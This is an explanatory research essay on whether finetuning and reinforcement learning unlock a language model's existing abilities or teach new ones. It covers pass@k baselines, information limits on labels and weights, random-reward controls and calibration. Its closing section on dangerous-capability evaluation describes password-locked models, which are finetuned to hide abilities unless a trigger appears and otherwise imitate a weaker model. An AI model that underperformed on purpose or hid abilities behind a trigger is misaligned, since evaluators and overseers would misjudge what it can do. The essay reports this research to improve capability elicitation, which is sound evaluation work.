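| Cut the number of examples or trained weights | A small number is enough | Gains need many more |
| Try new formats and subjects | Gains carry over | Gains stay close to the training data |
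| Run controls that should fail | The same training does little for an early checkpoint | It works on an early checkpoint too |
| Trace the cause | The behaviour depends on a feature that did the same job before training | It depends on something training built |

Every one of them can mislead.

### How well does the model do before training?

A single attempt with a plain prompt is a poor baseline. A common alternative is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail at $k=1$, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once at $k=256$.

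In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. In one run, training raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but lowered it with 256. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

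A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem will guess some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. So luck doesn't explain the result there, though the sample was small.

Pass@k can't be used for confidence, because a model that writes random percentages will eventually write a suitable one, and a single right or wrong answer doesn't show which percentage was suitable. The nearest equivalent is to compare the finetuned model's confidence with the best signal anyone can read from the model before finetuning, as Wang, Hofweber and colleagues did with Marin. Asking a strong model directly for a probability once may be enough to get that signal. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs about an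 event from many responses. In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but in weak models it was a much worse summary of that belief.

A model can also fail this test and still have the ability. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Some models saw the adding operation only inside longer problems that combined the two. They learned to use it there, but scored almost zero when asked to perform it alone. Testing the operation only on its own would have wrongly suggested that these models lacked it.

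### Can reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

Several replies to Yue and colleagues found cases where reinforcement learning does teach a new ability. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a made-up grammar, so they knew everything it had seen. The grammar has rules for shortening strings. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "a" in two steps. During pretraining, the model saw only single steps. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the right final symbol, and it began to go from "bae" to "a" directly, a valid move that skips the intermediate step. It later reused such shortcuts on other problems.

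Before this training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. But Abdulsalam and colleagues had limited answers to 256 tokens, and the step-by-step solutions to these problems were too long to fit. The untrained model may have been able to do every step but reached the token limit before finishing. It lacked a shorter way to reach the answer, so training did add an ability, though a smaller one than the jump from zero suggests. The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits.

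Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning often fails to teach a model to solve problems beyond its existing ability. GRPO, the algorithm they used, scores a group of attempts at each problem and compares each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with confidence values that a model never writes.

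Their fix is to have a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model being trained can solve, finetune on those solutions, and then return to reinforcement learning. They did this three times with each of five models. Pass@256 on three mathematics sets rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the written solutions came from outside the model, this result supports Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation more than it contradicts their finding about reinforcement learning.

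Qu argues that the general question has no answer, because the result depends on what the model can do when training starts. The table shows how one of Qu's models, Qwen3-1.7B, performed on problems that combine the two string operations. The reinforcement learning was the same in every row.

| Earlier supervised training | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
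| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

In the second row, the model could do each operation perfectly but never combined them, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. In the third, a few successes were enough for reinforcement learning to make the model more reliable and widen the range of problems it could solve. In the fourth, the main remaining improvement was in reliability.

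A test can easily miss a rare ability, as happened with another model, Gemma-3-1B. After learning both operations separately, it failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, yet reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 48%. Qu found in the logs that, before reinforcement learning, the model could occasionally solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems.

Even a precise success rate isn't enough to predict what training will do. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) cites evidence that problems with equal success rates before reinforcement learning can have consistently different rates afterwards. Yue and colleagues' result is best read as a finding about the training methods they tested. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning mostly sharpened existing behaviour. It likewise limits this finding to the methods it tested, and notes that it didn't test far longer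 training.

### How little training is enough?

If a little training produces a large gain, the model must have supplied most of the ability itself. Information theory makes this more exact, because a label with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits on average. Fifty examples labelled with whole percentages from 0 to 100 therefore carry at most

$$50\times\log_2 101\approx 333\text{ bits}$$

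A thousand right-or-wrong labels carry at most 1,000 bits of information, and fewer if most of them are the same. If 90% of the answers are right, the limit is 469 bits.

Suppose that a model already has a raw signal $s$, and finetuning only has to convert it into a probability:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}}$$

Training then has to supply just the two numbers $a$ and $b$. Here is roughly what that takes, compared with some larger jobs:

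| What the labels would have to supply | Bits |
|---|---|
| The two numbers $a$ and $b$, each to one part in a thousand | 20 |
| "Easy" or "hard" for each of 109 kinds of arithmetic question | 109 |
| One of eight accuracy levels for each of 50 subjects | 150 |
| Only the sign of each weight in a new probe on 3,584 activations | 3,584 |
| "Known" or "unknown" for each of 10,000 unrelated facts, half of them known | 10,000 |

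Fifty percentages or a thousand right-or-wrong marks contain too little information to specify an arbitrary new probe or list which facts a model knows. This is good evidence that GPT-3 didn't construct a new feature from the fifty examples in its prompt, and that chat models finetuned on a thousand marked answers relied heavily on what they already had. But either set of labels could indicate roughly which subjects are hard, so a small number of examples can't show whether the model used a sense of its own uncertainty or only general knowledge about which questions are hard.

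The limit also covers only the labels. The example questions give the model information about which subjects and formats to expect, and any answers included with them add more. A worked solution contains far more information than a label marking it correct.

Donoway and colleagues also point out that one label can sometimes provide much more than one bit of information. If there are 1,024 equally likely rules and only one predicts "yes" for a certain question, a "yes" takes the learner from 10 bits of uncertainty to none. The average gain is still within the limit, at about 0.01 bits, because the answer will almost always be "no". But the example shows why a model with a short list of candidate rules needs so few examples. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to settle which kind of answer to give.

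Donoway and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a model actually absorbs from its labels. Their excess description length, or EDL, adds up the model's loss on each example just before training on it, and subtracts the loss that the finished model would have on the same number of new examples:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before example $i$ and $\theta^*$ is the finished model. Suppose two models predict whether answers are right, and both start with a loss of 1 bit per label and end at 0.6. One stays at 1 bit for 20 examples and then drops straight to 0.6, so its EDL is 20 × 0.4 = 8 bits. The other improves steadily over 10,000 examples and has an EDL of about 2,000 bits. Although both reach the same loss, the first model's ability looks unlocked and the second's looks learned.

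Random labels give an EDL of about zero, because they contain nothing that helps on new examples. A model absorbs a burst of information at the start of training as it learns the output format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting the loss only on the answer itself, which for confidence would be the percentage. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to arithmetic, reading, science questions and several other tasks, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance.

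**Counting trained weights gives a tighter limit on what finetuning could have taught than counting labels does**, because everything the model learned in training, including from the questions, has to fit in those weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gain from finetuning the whole model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

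In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, which adjust the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along directions fixed in advance. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits over the whole run (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes), but the model could keep no more than 208 of them, which is too few to write out a course in arithmetic.

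That result also shows why the untrained model should be tested under the best available set-up. Elsewhere in the same paper, Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K at 88.2%. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from a poor starting set-up. Their results on six mathematics tests are harder to dismiss. Training 13 numbers raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

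Needing to train many weights is weaker evidence that finetuning taught an ability than needing only a few is that it unlocked one. The number needed also depends on the training method and on which weights are trained. With supervised finetuning instead of reinforcement learning, training the same 13 numbers reached only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised finetuning makes a model absorb both relevant and irrelevant details of each example. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found that training randomly placed weights failed completely when reinforcement learning started from a base model, whereas Morris and colleagues' model had already been instruction-tuned.

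### Does transfer show that an ability was already there?

If an ability works beyond the training examples, the model didn't just memorize them, but this doesn't show whether it acquired the ability before or during finetuning, because an unlocked ability and a well-learned one should both transfer. For example, Qwen3-4B rarely found shortcuts for logic circuits before training, yet the ones it learned worked with new variable names and on a pattern that its training had never required.

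Poor transfer is just as ambiguous, because a model can connect an existing signal to one kind of output but not another. GPT-4.1-mini may have done this with ratings and comparisons.

The pattern of transfer is more useful evidence than the amount. If confidence on subjects far from the finetuning data tracks a quantity that the model already computed before finetuning, as Yax and colleagues found with output consistency, that quantity is a good candidate for what finetuning unlocked.

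### Controls that should fail

The usual control for labels is to shuffle them. With finetuning, as with few-shot prompts, a drop in performance doesn't prove that the real labels taught the ability. Suppose that a model already has a perfect confidence signal and a researcher finetunes it on coin tosses marked "right" and "wrong". The expected Brier penalty for writing confidence $q$ is

$$\tfrac12(1-q)^2+\tfrac12q^2=\tfrac14+\left(q-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

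Training on shuffled targets teaches the model to ignore the signal, because it scores best by writing 50% for everything. So we would expect Gemma 3 4B to drop to chance after this training, as it did, whether the real targets had unlocked an existing ability to express confidence or taught a new one.

A random reward avoids this problem because it doesn't favour any answer. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in which a coin toss decided whether each attempt earned a reward. Earlier studies had found that models sometimes improve under such rewards. Mao and colleagues prove that the rewards contain no information about correctness, so training would run in exactly the same way with a different answer key. Any improvement therefore has to come from the model and the prompts.

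They applied this to checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. The problems were newly generated school arithmetic, so the model can't have memorized the answers. The table gives average gains in percentage points after 500 training steps.

| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Gain with correct rewards | Gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
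| Early in pretraining (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of the main stage of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Soon after the switch to more selective, task-focused data | Not given | 26.8 |

This experiment combines two controls, random rewards and an early checkpoint. At the early checkpoint, even correct rewards had no effect, so the later gains depended on what the model had learned from text in between. By the end of the main stage, correct rewards raised the model's score from 2.5% to about 82%, but random rewards still did little. Random rewards produced large gains only after the switch.

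The prompt also mattered, since an instruction naming the type of task was apparently enough to improve the model's performance on it. When Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run went above 23%.

However, the gains vary a lot from run to run. The average gain of 26.8 points comes mainly from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve checkpoints after the switch, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above 10 at only three. A large average gain is strong evidence that the model already had most of what it needed, but a failure is very weak evidence that it didn't. Mao and colleagues also allow that the model may only be learning to produce its answers more consistently.

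They didn't test confidence. To do so, one could have a base model answer questions and state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, reward it at random, and check whether the percentages became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This could reveal a ranking the model already had, but there would be no reason to expect the percentages to match how often its answers were right.

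Ashuach and colleagues used another model's features as a control. This control can show whether a model's information is private, but not whether it was present before finetuning.

### Does the new behaviour depend on an old feature?

The most direct evidence of unlocking is a feature of the base model that controls the trained model's behaviour, like the unknown-entity feature behind Gemma 2's refusals. But nearly everything a model learns uses features it had before. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model built its shortcuts from single steps it could already take. Damaging its ability to take those steps might well break the shortcuts too, but that wouldn't show it had the shortcuts from the start.

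For an ability to count as unlocked, a feature in the base model should already carry the relevant information, and connecting that feature to the output should be enough to produce most of the trained behaviour. To test this, a researcher could find a direction in a base model that ranks its answers by how likely they are to be correct, finetune the model to state its confidence, and then shift activations along the original direction. If the stated percentages rise and fall as predicted, and removing the direction also removes most of the gain from finetuning, then finetuning probably unlocked the ability. This test can still mislead, because the direction may represent the difficulty of the question rather than the model's confidence in its answer.

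*Bits That Count* controls whether a model has relevant knowledge before finetuning. Its experiments link the low-information pattern causally to that earlier knowledge, which supports the measure more strongly than a correlation across existing models would.

### Why the difference matters

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities before release. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods: prompting a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and finetuning the model on the dangerous task itself. If an ability is present but locked, prompting alone can badly understate what the model can do. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have sometimes brought out hidden abilities in models long after their release.

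Researchers test methods for eliciting abilities by hiding some on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) finetuned models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because the researchers know the ability is there, they know that a method that doesn't find it has failed. They can't check this with ordinary models, whose hidden abilities aren't known in advance. An ability that developers hid by finetuning may also be easier or harder to recover than one that pretraining left unused.

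For someone assessing danger, how hard it is to get an ability out of a model matters more than where the ability came from. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent ability may need so little data and computing power that people with few resources could unlock it, while teaching a model a new ability is a bigger and more predictable obstacle.

Behaviours also differ in how much effort it takes to get them from a model, which is a reason to treat "learned" and "unlocked" as the ends of a scale. Li and Liu describe behaviours that a model produces easily, those that appear only in many attempts, those it can reach only through a series of unlikely steps, and those it cannot reach. The boundaries between these groups depend on how much effort is allowed. Qu observes that a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000 can both count as already available.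 Making the first certain takes 2.3 bits of selection ($\log_2 5$) and making the second certain takes 16.6, with no natural dividing line between them.

Confidence training spans much of the scale from unlocking to learning. It is close to unlocking when it fits two numbers to a signal the model already has, and much closer to learning when the model has to learn which of its confident answers tend to be wrong in each subject.

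The difference also affects how far to trust a model that has become better calibrated. Suppose a developer finetunes a model's confidence on trivia and then uses it for medical questions. Existing signals, such as how settled an answer is, should still help to rank the answers. The model's confidence may be too high or too low overall, but 100 marked medical answers would show its overall accuracy to within about 5 points. What the model learned about its mistakes in trivia probably won't help, so some of its settled medical answers will be wrong and still carry high confidence. The developer would need marked answers from across medicine to find out where these errors occur.
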